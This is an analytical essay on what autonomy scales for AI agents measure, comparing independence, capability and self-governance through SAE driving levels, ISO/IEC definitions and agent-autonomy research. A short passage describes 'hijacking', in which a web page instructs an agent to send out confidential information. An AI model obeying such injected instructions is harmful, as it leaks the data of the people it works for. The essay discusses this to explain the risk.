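# What Levels-of-Autonomy Scales for AI Agents Measure: Independence, Capability or Self-Governance

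## What a level of autonomy is supposed to measure

An autonomy scale ranks systems in ordered levels of what its authors call autonomy. Researchers and companies have published several such scales for AI agents, which are programs in which a language model carries out tasks with software tools. Most of the scales follow the levels of driving automation, which run from a car that a person drives to a car that needs no driver. Most also define a level by how involved a human operator, the person who directs or supervises the system, remains while it works. In philosophy, autonomy has an older meaning, self-government, and the force of some arguments and laws about AI depends on which meaning their authors intended.

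Suppose a company deploys a coding agent twice, with the same model and the same task. In the first deployment, the agent proposes a command, such as deleting a file or running a test, and the command runs only after a programmer approves it. In the second, the programmer has given standing permission, and the agent edits, tests and installs until it finishes or gets stuck. Did the agent's autonomy change, and if so, in what sense?

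Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has settings for both arrangements. In "Manual" mode, the user reviews every action, while bypassPermissions mode skips the approval prompts. According to Anthropic's documentation, the program around the model enforces the permission rules, and instructions in a prompt affect what the model tries to do but not what the program allows. A programmer can therefore switch between the two arrangements by changing a setting, without changing the trained model.

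The new setting raised the agent's autonomy if autonomy means working without anyone's approval, but left it unchanged if autonomy means what the agent can accomplish. Autonomy could also mean pursuing aims that are the agent's own. A settings file is unlikely to show whether an agent has such aims, and it is far from clear that either deployment had any.

People also define "agent" differently, so the word does not settle the matter. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, compare definitions from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic defines them as systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". OpenAI's definition requires independence, so the coding agent that waits for approval may not qualify. Anthropic's is closer to self-direction. Anthropic's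 *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of millions of interactions between people and agents, defines an agent less restrictively, as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. This definition leaves open how much autonomy an agent has, and a scale needs that variation to rank agents.

### Ordinal scales and operationalization

Levels form an ordinal scale, which means they give the order of agents but not the distances between them. On the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, the textbook example, diamond sits at 10, corundum at 9 and topaz at 8 because each scratches the next, but the step from corundum to diamond is much larger than the step from topaz to corundum. Any relabelling that keeps the order keeps all the information, so levels 1, 2 and 3 could as well be 1, 5 and 40. An agent at level 4 is therefore not necessarily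 twice as autonomous as one at level 2, and a one-level step at the bottom of the scale need not be the same size as one at the top.

Averages are unreliable for the same reason. In its 2026 study, Anthropic had its model Claude score individual tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) from 1 to 10 for autonomy, then took the mean within clusters of similar calls. Suppose the calls in one cluster score 2 and 9, and the calls in another score 5 and 5. The first cluster has the higher mean, 5.5 against 5. If the top of the scale is compressed so that 9 becomes 7, with every level still in the same order, the first cluster's mean drops to 4.5 and the ranking reverses. This probably doesn't affect Anthropic's broad picture, in which the clusters are far apart, but a gap of a few tenths between two clusters means very little.

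An order also has to rank things by some property, and nobody can observe autonomy directly. To operationalize a concept is to replace it with something observable that one can rate or count. Economists operationalize poverty when they count a household as poor if its income falls below a set line. For autonomy, the same study used turn duration, the time from when Claude Code starts working to when it stops because it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

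Anthropic calls turn duration an "imperfect proxy for autonomy", and its imperfections illustrate the two ways in which an operationalization can fail.

The length of an agent's turn can track something other than autonomy. A faster model finishes the same job in a shorter turn, and so does an agent that splits the job among several helpers, so measured autonomy falls even though the human does as much as before. A slow file backup that runs for three hours would score higher than nearly every coding session. Clarifying questions also lower the score, because each one ends the turn, yet an agent that knows when to ask is arguably a better agent. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones.

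An operationalization can also merge several properties into one number. Turn duration reflects how long users let the agent run, how hard the tasks are and how efficient the product is, and Anthropic reports that it could observe only the net result. Human involvement can also be measured in more than one way. New users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But the rate at which users interrupted the agent mid-task also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to around 9% among experienced ones. Experienced users therefore granted more autonomy as measured by approvals, but less as measured by interruptions. Anthropic's explanation, which seems right, is that people move from checking each action beforehand to watching and stepping in. A single grade for operator involvement would hide that shift.

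The two failures call for different repairs. A proxy that tracks the wrong property needs replacing, and one that merges several properties needs splitting.

### Three candidates

An autonomy scale might measure independence, which means working without the involvement of a specified party in a specified respect. The coding agent with standing permission is independent of the programmer in that it doesn't need her approval, but it still depends on her for its task, and she can still interrupt it.

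Capability is what a system can accomplish, and how reliably, regardless of what it is permitted to do. A very capable agent may have to wait for human approval before it acts, while a crude program may run unsupervised for years.

Self-governance means directing one's conduct by one's own aims or principles. *Human autonomy, technological automation (and reverse)* (Chiodo, 2021) traces the word "autonomy" to the Greek for "self" and "law". Kant used it in that sense when he called autonomy the will's property of being a law to itself. Later philosophers such as Harry Frankfurt asked instead what makes a person's motives count as her own.

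Independence and capability are easy to confuse because they often rise together. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Presumably people step in less when the agent gets more right. On Anthropic's public API, humans took part in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic offers two explanations that don't concern what the model can do: approving every step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and complex tasks may come from experienced users, who grant more freedom.

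Other figures from the same study indicate that autonomy and capability are different properties. If autonomy depended only on capability, the longest turns should have jumped in length with each new model, but they lengthened smoothly across releases. The study also cites an estimate by METR, a research organization that tests what AI models can do, that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, could succeed half the time at tasks that would take a human nearly five hours. The 99.9th percentile turn at the time lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the comparison is loose, since METR's figure is the time a human would need and the turn length is the time the agent ran. It still concludes that people grant models less latitude than the models could handle, which makes sense only if latitude and capability are separate quantities.

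Definitions of autonomy still blur capability and independence. Lassiter and Bent make autonomy one of five dimensions of agent-like behaviour and describe it as a "capacity to operate without external guidance". An agent that waits for approval may well have this capacity without using it. The coding agent's two deployments are therefore equally autonomous if the stress falls on "capacity", but differ if it falls on "without external guidance".

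Chiodo finds it paradoxical that engineers apply "autonomy" to vehicles, when Kant chose the word for what is essentially human. She contrasts it with "automation", which is related to a Greek verb meaning to act offhand or unadvisedly. Her explanation is that people want machines to take over the burden of responsibility. A more mundane explanation would be that engineers wanted a word for needing less supervision, and "autonomy" was already available. The early engineering literature used "automation" instead.

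### Ten levels of automation

The format of numbered levels goes back to Sheridan and Verplank (1978), *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a technical report on how people remotely control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. Divers were reaching depths beyond which the work became too dangerous and expensive, and nobody could yet build a robot to do it alone. The work had to be split between a person at the surface and a computer, and Sheridan and Verplank laid out ten ways to do this.

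Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) restated the list in the form that later writers usually repeat. At level 1 the human makes every decision and takes every action. The computer offers a complete set of alternatives at level 2, a few at level 3 and one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto the suggestion before carrying it out. From level 7 on it acts without waiting for the human. It always tells the human afterwards at level 7, only if asked at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 the computer decides everything and ignores the human.

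These definitions cover only the human's share of the task, which shrinks as the number grows, and not how difficult the task is or how well the computer does it. But the levels differ in more than one way. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how many options the computer offers, levels 5 and 6 in whether the computer needs the human's approval to act or can go ahead unless she objects, and levels 7 to 9 in whether she finds out about the action afterwards. The list has no level for a computer that offers a complete set of options, lets the human choose, and never reports what it did.

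In 2000, Parasuraman and colleagues partly addressed this problem by grading four functions separately: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Designers can automate each to a different degree. The coding agent that waits for approval reads the files, diagnoses the bug and picks a command without help, and the human is involved only in approving its execution. A single score would have to be an average of the four functions or the score for just one of them.

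Four grades do not always produce a ranking. One system clearly ranks above another only if it is at least as high on every function and higher on at least one. If one system is high on analysis and low on action, and another is the reverse, neither ranks above the other. A single number avoids this problem and is easier to put in a regulation or on a product page, which may be why the driving levels and the agent scales that copy them use one again.

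Both works described degrees of automation, which means functioning without human intervention under specified conditions. The term does not imply that the machine governs itself.

### Four test cases

Four cases test what a given scale measures. The table places each on the ten-level list, with the employee in the computer's role.

| Case | Who approves the steps | What it can do | Level on the ten-level list |
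|---|---|---|---|
| A. A backup script that runs unattended every night | Nobody | Copy files | 8: it keeps a log for anyone who looks |
| B. A coding agent that needs approval for every command | The programmer | Write, test and repair software | 5 |
| C. The same agent with standing permission | Nobody | The same as B | 7: it reports when it has finished |
| D. An employee whose supervisor approves each step | The supervisor | The same work as B, to a similar standard | 5 |

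The script ranks highest because the ten levels concern only what part the human plays while the job runs, and no human is involved when it runs at two in the morning. This is so even though the script arguably decides nothing, since its author fixed every step in advance.

Comparing B and C separates independence from capability, because they are the same agent under two permission settings. If a scale ranks C above B, the ranking reflects the difference in permission. A scale that puts them on the same level is measuring something the permission didn't change, most likely capability.

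Neither A nor C needs approval, and they differ only in capability. A and B separate the two senses of autonomy more sharply, because the script (A) is more independent but the agent (B) is far more capable. Anyone who ranks A and B by autonomy therefore has to choose between independence and capability.

B and D separate self-governance from the other two senses. Suppose the employee is a programmer about as capable as the agent, and both need approval before every step. A scale of operator involvement must put them on the same level. Yet the employee presumably has her own reasons for doing the work, and she may think the supervisor's method is wrong, say so, and resign. Needing approval doesn't change any of this. Whether the agent has anything similar is an open question, and we can't settle it by looking at its approval settings.

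The comparison between B and D is also the easiest to dispute. Independence is always independence in some particular respect, so a sceptic could reply that the freedom to resign is just another respect in which the employee is independent of her supervisor. On that view, the scale omits a kind of independence, not a separate property.

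## How driving levels divide a task between human and machine

The driving levels come from SAE International, an association of aerospace, car and commercial-vehicle engineers. SAE first issued them in 2014 in document J3016, which it has revised every few years. It worked with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) on the April 2021 edition, SAE International's *J3016* (2021). The two bodies also published the text as ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), which differs only in its number, name and small editorial details. The newest revision, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), dated 20 September 2026, keeps the six levels but rewords their descriptions.

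### The parts of the driving task

The levels apply to features, such as adaptive cruise control or automated parking, and one car can have several features at different levels. A feature's level depends on which parts of driving it takes over, so SAE first divided driving into parts.

The largest part is the dynamic driving task, which is everything a driver does from moment to moment to operate a vehicle in traffic. An earlier edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018) lists six subtasks: steering, controlling speed, monitoring the surroundings, responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and making the vehicle noticeable with lights and signals. SAE groups monitoring and responding as "object and event detection and response". If a dog runs into the road, this includes noticing the dog, recognising that it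 is in the way, and braking.

SAE leaves strategic decisions out of the dynamic driving task. It treats whether, when, where and by which route to travel as the user's decisions, even when navigation software picks the route. If a passenger enters the wrong city and the car drives there flawlessly, the car has still performed the whole dynamic driving task.

Fallback is the response when the driving task can't continue as normal, because something has broken or the vehicle is leaving the conditions it was designed for. A person can fall back by taking over the driving or by bringing the vehicle to a "minimal risk condition", such as parking it on the shoulder with the hazard lights on. An automated system can fall back only in the second way. SAE treats driving and fallback as separate functions because a system that can drive can't necessarily perform fallback. For example, a feature may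 drive well in a traffic jam but still need a person when it reaches a crash scene.

The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the feature is supposed to work, including types of road, weather, speed and time of day. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that operates only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph.

### Five questions and six levels

SAE derives a feature's level from five questions about what it does and where and when it works. A feature that neither steers nor controls speed is Level 0. One that does either is Level 1, and one that does both at once is Level 2. A Level 3 feature also performs all the detection and response, and a Level 4 feature also performs the fallback. A Level 5 feature does all of this with no limit on where or when it works.

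| Level | Steering and speed | Detection and response | Fallback | Domain | Person in the vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Person | Person | Person | Not applicable | Driver |
| 1, driver assistance | One each | Person | Person | Limited | Driver |
| 2, partial | System | Person | Person | Limited | Driver |
| 3, conditional | System | System | Person | Limited | Fallback-ready user |
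| 4, high | System | System | System | Limited | Passenger |
| 5, full | System | System | System | Unlimited | Passenger |

Under the first question, a feature counts only if it does its part on a sustained basis and responds to events outside the car. Ordinary cruise control holds a set speed whatever the car in front does, so SAE puts it at Level 0. Automatic emergency braking responds to events, but only for a moment, so it doesn't count as driving automation either. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps its distance from the car in front, is Level 1.

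At Levels 1 and 2 the person is the driver, even if she is not steering or using the pedals. The system detects only some events, so she has to watch the road, do the rest of the detecting and responding herself, and step in when needed.

At Level 3 the driver no longer has to watch the road, but she must be "receptive", meaning able to respond if the system prompts her to intervene or if something obviously breaks. SAE's example of being receptive is a person who notices a telephone ringing without having monitored it beforehand. In the 2018 edition, SAE expected a Level 3 system to keep driving for at least several seconds after the prompt.

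At Level 4 the driver becomes a passenger and may fall asleep. When a car with a Level 4 feature for freeways reaches the end of the freeway, it can prompt her to take over. If she doesn't, it brings itself to a minimal risk condition. Level 5 removes the limits on the domain, so the system can drive wherever and whenever a typically skilled person could. As of early 2026 no system had reached Level 5, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE*, which puts Waymo's driverless taxis at Level 4.

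The line between Levels 3 and 4 has evidently caused the most trouble. SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) lists a clearer distinction between them among that year's main changes. SAE's 2026 descriptions separate the two levels by whether a person has to drive. At Level 3 a person must drive after an alert or an evident malfunction, while at Level 4 "human driving" is "not needed to mitigate risk". SAE warns that these phrases are not the definitions, but they are harder to mistake for grades than the older names "conditional" and "high".

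### Levels follow the design

A driving feature's level describes what the manufacturer intends the human and the machine each to do while the feature is on. It does not depend on how well the feature drives. SAE International describes the levels as "assigned, rather than measured" and holds that no set of tests could conclusively establish a feature's level.

SAE accepts some odd-looking consequences of this. A person who falls asleep while using a Level 3 feature is still its fallback-ready user, even though she must not sleep. A prototype designed for Level 4 stays at Level 4 during road tests, even though a test driver supervises it and takes the wheel when necessary. A feature designed for Level 5 doesn't automatically drop to Level 4 when it encounters a road it can't handle.

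People can die when a driver doesn't perform the role the system expects of them. In October 2025, a Changan car in an assisted-driving mode hit a stalled truck on a Chinese expressway, killing three members of one family. The driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds, according to City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability*, and investigators named over-reliance on the system and distraction as the main causes. Under SAE's definitions, a person using a Level 1 or 2 feature remains the driver throughout, however little driving they do.

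A manufacturer isn't entirely free to choose its feature's level. SAE gives the example of a feature that occasionally relies on a remote person to perform the fallback, which makes it Level 3 rather than Level 4. The design and the instructions to the user determine the level, so a brochure can state the wrong one. But outsiders will find this hard to check, because SAE also notes that nobody can derive the answers to its questions empirically. Anthropic's turn duration, by contrast, was easy to measure but only loosely related to autonomy.

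### A shuttle at Level 4 and a car at Level 2

Suppose an airport runs a slow shuttle between two terminals on a single fenced route. The shuttle steers, controls its speed, stops for a suitcase on the track, and comes to a safe halt if a sensor fails. Nobody on board helps operate it. The answers to the first four questions are all yes, and the shuttle's domain is limited to one route, so it is Level 4. SAE counts airport shuttles and people movers on enclosed courses as Level 4 vehicles, and notes that they have existed for decades.

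Suppose a carmaker sells a system that handles motorways, roundabouts, city streets and rain on most of the country's roads. Its owner has to correct it perhaps once a month. The system steers and controls speed, but the maker designed it on the understanding that she watches the road at all times and steps in when it misses something. Because completing the detection and response is her job, the system is Level 2, and it would still be Level 2 if she had to correct it only once a year.

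Most engineers would surely consider the car the greater achievement. It could probably learn the shuttle's route quickly, while the shuttle would be useless on a motorway. SAE similarly compares a Level 4 people mover with a Level 3 feature that operates on open roads in bad weather, and concludes that the Level 3 feature has to clear "a significantly higher technological bar".

The shuttle does have one ability that the car may lack, which is to handle its own failures without human help. A level therefore partly reflects ability, since a feature has to be good enough for its role. But it has to be good enough only within its domain, and driving on a fenced track at walking pace requires little ability.

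SAE acknowledges that this happens because it combined two independent things, a system's role and the conditions in which it performs that role, into one set of levels "for simplicity". Below Level 5, the level doesn't depend on the size of the domain. A feature that parks cars in one garage and a feature that drives all over a city can both be Level 4. SAE therefore wants people to state the domain along with the level. Once they do, the shuttle is ahead on role and the car is ahead on domain, so neither ranks above the other. Parasuraman and colleagues' four separate grades present the same difficulty.

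SAE goes further and calls the levels nominal rather than ordinal, which means the numbers are only names, like those on football shirts. According to SAE, Level 4 is not "better" or more sophisticated than Level 2, and won't necessarily arrive later. SAE also rules out fractional levels, but Chinese carmakers advertised "L2.9 smart driving", City News Service reports in an article on China's mandatory standards for assisted and automated driving. The label implies that the car is almost at Level 3, but it is unclear what that would require of the driver, who has to watch the road at Level 2 and doesn't at Level 3.

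The levels are probably more than "nominal", because each gives the system all that the level below gives it, and more. They rank systems by how much of the task they are meant to do, not by skill, so a regulator who cares about skill has to require it separately. China's standard for Level 3 and 4 systems, which takes effect in July 2027, requires them to drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive human, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*. J3016 contains no such requirement, and SAE states that a level implies no judgement about performance.

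### Why SAE rejects the word "autonomous"

SAE doesn't call these vehicles autonomous, though people usually do. The 2018 and 2021 editions of J3016 both list "autonomous" among the deprecated terms, which SAE avoids because they are imprecise or often misused. Its two main reasons for avoiding "autonomous" concern different senses of the word.

SAE International's first objection to the word "autonomous" is about independence. It explains that robotics and AI researchers have long used the word for systems with the "ability and authority to make decisions independently and self-sufficiently". Over time, people broadened it to cover everything a system does, making it a synonym for "automated". SAE says this broader use obscures whether a vehicle depends on outside parties for important functions, such as collecting data. If a vehicle depends on communication or cooperation with outside parties,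 SAE wants people to call it "cooperative rather than autonomous". If it performs all its functions by itself, SAE concedes that it "may indeed be autonomous".

A vehicle's level is largely separate from how much it depends on people outside it. In August 2026 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry programme affiliated with SAE, published guidance on training remote assistants, who support driverless vehicles from elsewhere. Its announcement called remote assistance an important function for supporting vehicles at Levels 4 and 5 (AVSC, 2026). This help doesn't lower a vehicle's level as long as the vehicle performs its own fallback. A Level 1 cruise control that relies on its own radar may need nobody outside the car, although the driver does most of the driving. The levels record how much a vehicle depends on its driver, so a vehicle that needs no driver can still depend on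 a control room. SAE would reserve "autonomous" for vehicles that depend on neither. A separate SAE International document, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025), covers vehicles that cooperate.

SAE also complains that people disagree about where autonomy begins. Some use the word only for Level 5, others use it for every level, and some American state laws apply it to roughly Level 3 and above.

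SAE's second reason is that autonomy in jurisprudence means the capacity for self-governance, and even the most advanced driving systems "are not 'self-governing'". They run on algorithms and obey users' commands.

Nicols speaks for the people behind J3016 in SAE Update's *Navigating the language of vehicle autonomy* (2022). One of his objections to "autonomous" is that the word suggests self-governance, whereas driving systems are programmed and follow an algorithm. This argument is weak, because he also allows that vehicles in the distant future might operate of their own accord, and those vehicles would presumably run on algorithms too. If so, running on an algorithm can't rule out self-governance. It is also unclear why it should, unless one can show that human decisions don't come from a comparable process.

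The argument from obedience is better, because a driving system's purposes come from someone else, however much of the work it takes over. SAE acknowledges that some fleets of driverless taxis may automate timing, routes and even the choice of destination, but they do so "in accordance with purposes defined by the user", in this case whoever dispatches the vehicles.

### Autonomy, automation and heteronomy in ISO/IEC 22989

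The international standard for AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), defines autonomy narrowly. It calls a system autonomous only if the system can change its own goal, or the domain it is meant for, with nobody outside it intervening, controlling or overseeing. A system that works without human intervention under specified conditions is "automated". One that operates "under the constraint of external intervention, control or oversight" is "heteronomous", Kant's word for a will that takes its law from outside itself.

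The ISO/IEC standard defines an AI agent as an automated entity that senses and responds to its environment and acts to achieve its goals. It also describes AI systems as working with "varying levels of automation", whereas the phrase in the EU's AI Act is "varying levels of autonomy". Under the standard's definitions, an agent doesn't have to be autonomous.

Even a fully automated Level 5 car isn't autonomous as ISO/IEC defines the term. It can drive anywhere a person can, with nobody at the wheel, but it can't give itself a new purpose. It is also heteronomous to the extent that a passenger can tell it where to go and when to stop.

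The definition is closer to self-governance than anything in the driving levels, because it mentions goals. But it also requires the capability to modify the goal and independence from outside control while doing so. Even a very simple device seems able to meet all these conditions. A thermostat that uses a random number generator to set a new target temperature every night changes its own goal without oversight, yet it would be strange to call it self-governing.

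To decide which changes of goal count, one needs an account of what makes a goal the system's own, and the definition doesn't provide one. A defender could reply that the thermostat's real goal never changes, since it always pursues whatever temperature the generator picks. That seems fair, but the same reply applies to any program whose changes of goal follow from how someone built it, and then perhaps no machine could qualify. The neighbouring definitions don't help much, since an AI agent is defined as acting to achieve "its goals" and an AI system as producing outputs for "human-defined objectives".

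### The four test cases under both standards

J3016 covers only road vehicles, but later writers, including Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, have applied its levels to AI agents. J3016's five questions also have rough answers for the backup script, the coding agent and the employee. The table treats the employee as if she were a system.

| Case | Driving level, by analogy | ISO/IEC term |
|---|---|---|
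| A. Backup script that runs unattended | 0 or 4 | Automated |
| B. Coding agent that needs approval for every command | 2 | Heteronomous |
| C. The same agent with standing permission | 3 or 4 | Automated, and heteronomous if the programmer can interrupt |
| D. Employee whose supervisor approves each step | 2 | Heteronomous, and arguably autonomous |

The script's SAE level depends on details that didn't matter on the ten-level list. If it copies files without checking anything, it resembles ordinary cruise control and gets Level 0. If it notices that the disk is full, stops, and keeps the last good backup, it handles events and performs its own fallback within a tiny domain, which makes it Level 4. SAE's levels depend partly on whether the system handles events, and to that extent they include a minimum of capability.

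Level 2 fits B only approximately, because a Level 2 driver supervises while the car acts and could not approve every movement of the brakes in advance. The agent in C is Level 3 if its design relies on the programmer to step in when it gets stuck, and Level 4 if it can always restore the code to a working state and stop.

Whether B and C are at different levels depends on who decided to require the approvals. If the maker designed one mode for use with approvals and another for use without them, these are two features at two levels. SAE allows for this when it describes a car with a Level 2 highway feature and a Level 4 parking feature that use much of the same hardware and software. But if the maker designed the agent only for running alone, and a nervous programmer insists on approving each command anyway, she is like the test driver in the Level 4 prototype, and the agent keeps its higher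 level. The driving levels track the independence that the designers intended, which may be more or less than the system actually gets.

ISO/IEC's terms separate the cases differently, because a system may be both "autonomous" and "heteronomous", or neither. ISO/IEC defines heteronomy by the conditions under which a system operates, and autonomy by what the system can do to its own goals. The script may be neither, since it can't change its goal and nobody oversees it at two in the morning, unless we count its author's choices as control from outside. The employee may be both, since she works under oversight but can give up the goal and resign without asking anyone.

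### Whether a role is itself a kind of autonomy

The driving levels measure the system's independence from the user, in both driving and fallback, under the conditions the designers chose. They do not measure overall capability, as the shuttle shows, and SAE denies that even the most advanced systems govern themselves.

Someone could object that anything with a role of its own already has autonomy. When an employee no longer needs sign-off, people say she has more autonomy at work, whether or not she chose the company's aims. A Level 4 feature seems to be in a similar position. It determines when and how the car must pull over. Up to Level 3, the system must disengage as soon as the user asks, but at Levels 4 and 5 it may delay. That looks like authority over a person, and SAE mentions "authority" in describing what roboticists meant by "autonomous".

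If autonomy means independence, a system that performs a role without a person is autonomous with respect to that person and that role. Its authority to delay a passenger who wants to take over is quite narrow, though. SAE permits the delay to make the handover smooth or to prevent a hazard, for instance when the car is in a tight curve or travelling in a close convoy. The passenger still decides whether she will drive, and the system affects only how soon. SAE even discourages saying that a driver "does not have control", partly because the phrase could wrongly suggest that humans have lost all authority.

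The objection doesn't show that the levels measure self-governance. One Level 5 car might go wherever its passenger tells it to, while another chooses its own destinations for its own reasons but stops to let people out on request. Both are Level 5 because they perform the entire driving task and the fallback in all conditions. SAE excludes the choice of destination from the driving task, so the levels don't distinguish between the two cars.

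A description of a person's role also leaves out their motives. A chauffeur who loves the work and one who drives under threat both do everything for their passengers that a Level 5 system would do, so the same description would fit both. When we say that an employee who no longer needs sign-off has gained autonomy, we assume that she has her own aims and judgements and now has more room to act on them. Giving a car a larger role also removes a constraint, but it doesn't show whether the car has any aims to act on.

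## Autonomy as independence from an operator

A complete claim of independence has four parts: a system *x* is independent of a party *y*, in a respect *z*, over a period *t*. For example, a graduate who pays her own rent no longer relies on her parents to house her, but she may still need them to guarantee the lease, and she may move back in with them next year.

A coding agent with standing permission to run commands does not need the programmer's approval for each one until the session ends, but it relies on the company that runs its model for every word it generates. "More autonomous" could therefore mean independent of more parties, in more respects, or for longer.

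Few scales specify all four parts. In the ten levels that Parasuraman and colleagues restated, the party is always the human who shares the task, but the respect changes from choosing among options to approving an action to hearing about it afterwards. In SAE's levels, the party is the driver, the respects are driving and fallback, and the period is the time the feature is switched on. Turn duration, which Anthropic used as its proxy, measures the period and holds the party and the respect roughly fixed. A comparison between two of these scales can be wrong just because they define the parts differently.

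### Needing no help and needing no permission

Research on software agents treated autonomy as relational long before language models. *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (Castelfranchi, 1995) calls autonomy "a relational concept" and distinguishes between autonomy from the environment and autonomy from other agents. *Founding Agents Autonomy on Dependence Theory* (Castelfranchi, 2000) bases autonomy from other agents on dependence. If an agent lacks something it needs for a task, such as an ability, a piece of knowledge or a resource, and relies on another agent to supply it, the first agent is not autonomous from the second for that task.

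On this account, an agent may lack more than permission. The coding agent may have standing permission to run any command and still be unable to update a database until the programmer types in a password. In *Founding Autonomy*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2004) accordingly tie each claim of autonomy to a goal and a needed resource, and list several kinds of autonomy, including autonomy about goals, about norms and in delegation. They also note that belonging to an organisation limits an agent's autonomy but can increase it by providing powers and resources. For example, an employee has to follow the company's procedures but gets access to its passwords and budget.

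Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues, who study teams of people and robots, distinguish two dimensions of autonomy. Self-sufficiency is the degree to which something can take care of itself, usually in relation to a task. A robot may be able to find its way around an office but not outdoors. Self-directedness is freedom from outside constraints. A coding agent that has full permission but lacks a password it needs is self-directed but not self-sufficient. An agent that needs approval for every command isn't self-directed, but it may still be self-sufficient if it would finish the job correctly when left alone.

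The two dimensions help explain why independence and capability tend to rise together. People get involved either because the agent can't manage without them or because they have reserved a decision for themselves. Greater capability removes only the first reason. "Self-directedness" is a slightly misleading name, though, since an agent can be free of constraints without having any direction of its own.

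Castelfranchi's autonomy from the environment matters more now than it probably seemed to in 1995. He wanted an agent's architecture to give it control over its own beliefs and goals, through what he called a "double filter" against influence. One of his examples, named after Pascal, is that promises and threats can't change an agent's beliefs, and others can only offer evidence. An agent would also adopt someone else's goal only out of self-interest.

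Agents built on language models have much weaker filters. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes "hijacking", in which a malicious third party instructs an agent to send out confidential information. The instruction can be in a web page that the agent reads while working. A coding agent with standing permission is independent of the programmer, but hijacking makes it depend on a stranger. It is more exposed than an agent that needs approval, because nobody looks at the command before it runs.

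### Five roles for the user

According to *Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction*, research on human-robot interaction has mostly used "autonomy" to mean how far a robot works without continuous supervision or intervention by a human operator. The paper contrasts this "relatively narrow" use with the many accounts of human autonomy outside robotics. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) applies the narrow use to AI agents.

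"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" adapts a robotics definition of autonomy, "the ability to operate without a human operator for a protracted period of time". It defines autonomy as how far a developer has designed an agent to work "without user involvement". This replaces ability with design and the human operator with a user, and drops the protracted period. The user is whoever issues the initial request, human or AI, and involvement ranges from direct control to light supervision. Because autonomy is a matter of design, a developer can use the same model and tools to build an agent at any of five levels, each named after the user's role.

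Feng and colleagues follow one task through all five levels. A user asks an agent to help her understand how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. The agent can browse the web, run code and write documents on a computer it shares with her.

At Level 1, the user is the *operator*. She plans the research, and the agent assists. When she opens a search engine, the agent suggests queries, and when she opens a code editor to chart a dataset, it suggests completions. It doesn't act on a suggestion until she approves it.

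At Level 2 she is a *collaborator* and edits a plan the agent has drafted. She has it read the reports and handles the hypotheses and data analysis herself. When the agent hits a paywall, it tells her, and she decides to skip the article. If it starts repeating the same search or citing papers that don't exist, she can take over its share of the work.

At Level 3 the agent does the planning and the work, and the user is its *consultant*. She thinks it is too early for statistics, so the agent rewrites the plan without them. It asks her which areas of the literature to explore further and checks its references with her. She can pause the agent and request changes, but she can't take control of it, and she comments on its document instead of editing it.

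At Level 4, the user is an *approver*, who lists in advance which actions need her approval, such as logging in to a site. The agent shows her its plan but doesn't ask for feedback. It asks for passwords when it reaches a login screen and otherwise ignores articles it can't open. If an analysis tool requires a key she doesn't have, the agent reworks the analysis to avoid the tool. Before writing the report, it proposes a casual style with bullet points and asks her to confirm, whereas a Level 3 agent might have asked what she wanted from the report.

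At Level 5 she is an *observer*. The agent turns her request into a finished report, changing its plan as it learns more and working around whatever blocks it. She can read its activity log and shut it down completely with an emergency off-switch, but she can't give it input or alter its course.

Even at Level 5, the highest level, an agent isn't independent of the user in every respect. It needs no help, approval or advice from her, but she can still switch it off. Feng and colleagues leave open what monitoring she should have. How useful the switch is depends on that monitoring, because she has to know when to press it.

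The definition of a user also limits the scale. The user is whoever made the request, so an agent at any level got its task from someone else. An agent that started work nobody had requested would have no user, so it could not be placed on the scale.

Each role also combines several aspects of independence that can vary separately. The coding agent that needs approval for every command plans its own work, like a Level 3 agent, but can't execute anything without consent, like a Level 1 agent. The agent with standing permission doesn't seek approval, like a Level 5 agent, but the programmer can type a correction at any time, which Level 5 excludes. Level 4 is probably the nearest fit for this agent, if it stops only when it is stuck.

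Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. They use "intention" loosely, to mean whatever prompts an action, so that the definition can cover software. In their example, an agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency but a lot of autonomy, because it runs continuously in the background and does many sums without supervision. Another agent has more agency because it has many tools, but less autonomy because it deliberately asks its user for feedback.

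The calculator agent is close to the backup script, and similar agents exist in practice. In Anthropic's autonomy scores for tool calls, routine checks on whether a system was still running averaged 8.0 out of 10, trading cryptocurrency for profit averaged 7.7, and automatic meeting reminders averaged 7.6. These results should not be surprising if the scores measure independence, since people rarely supervise automatic reminders.

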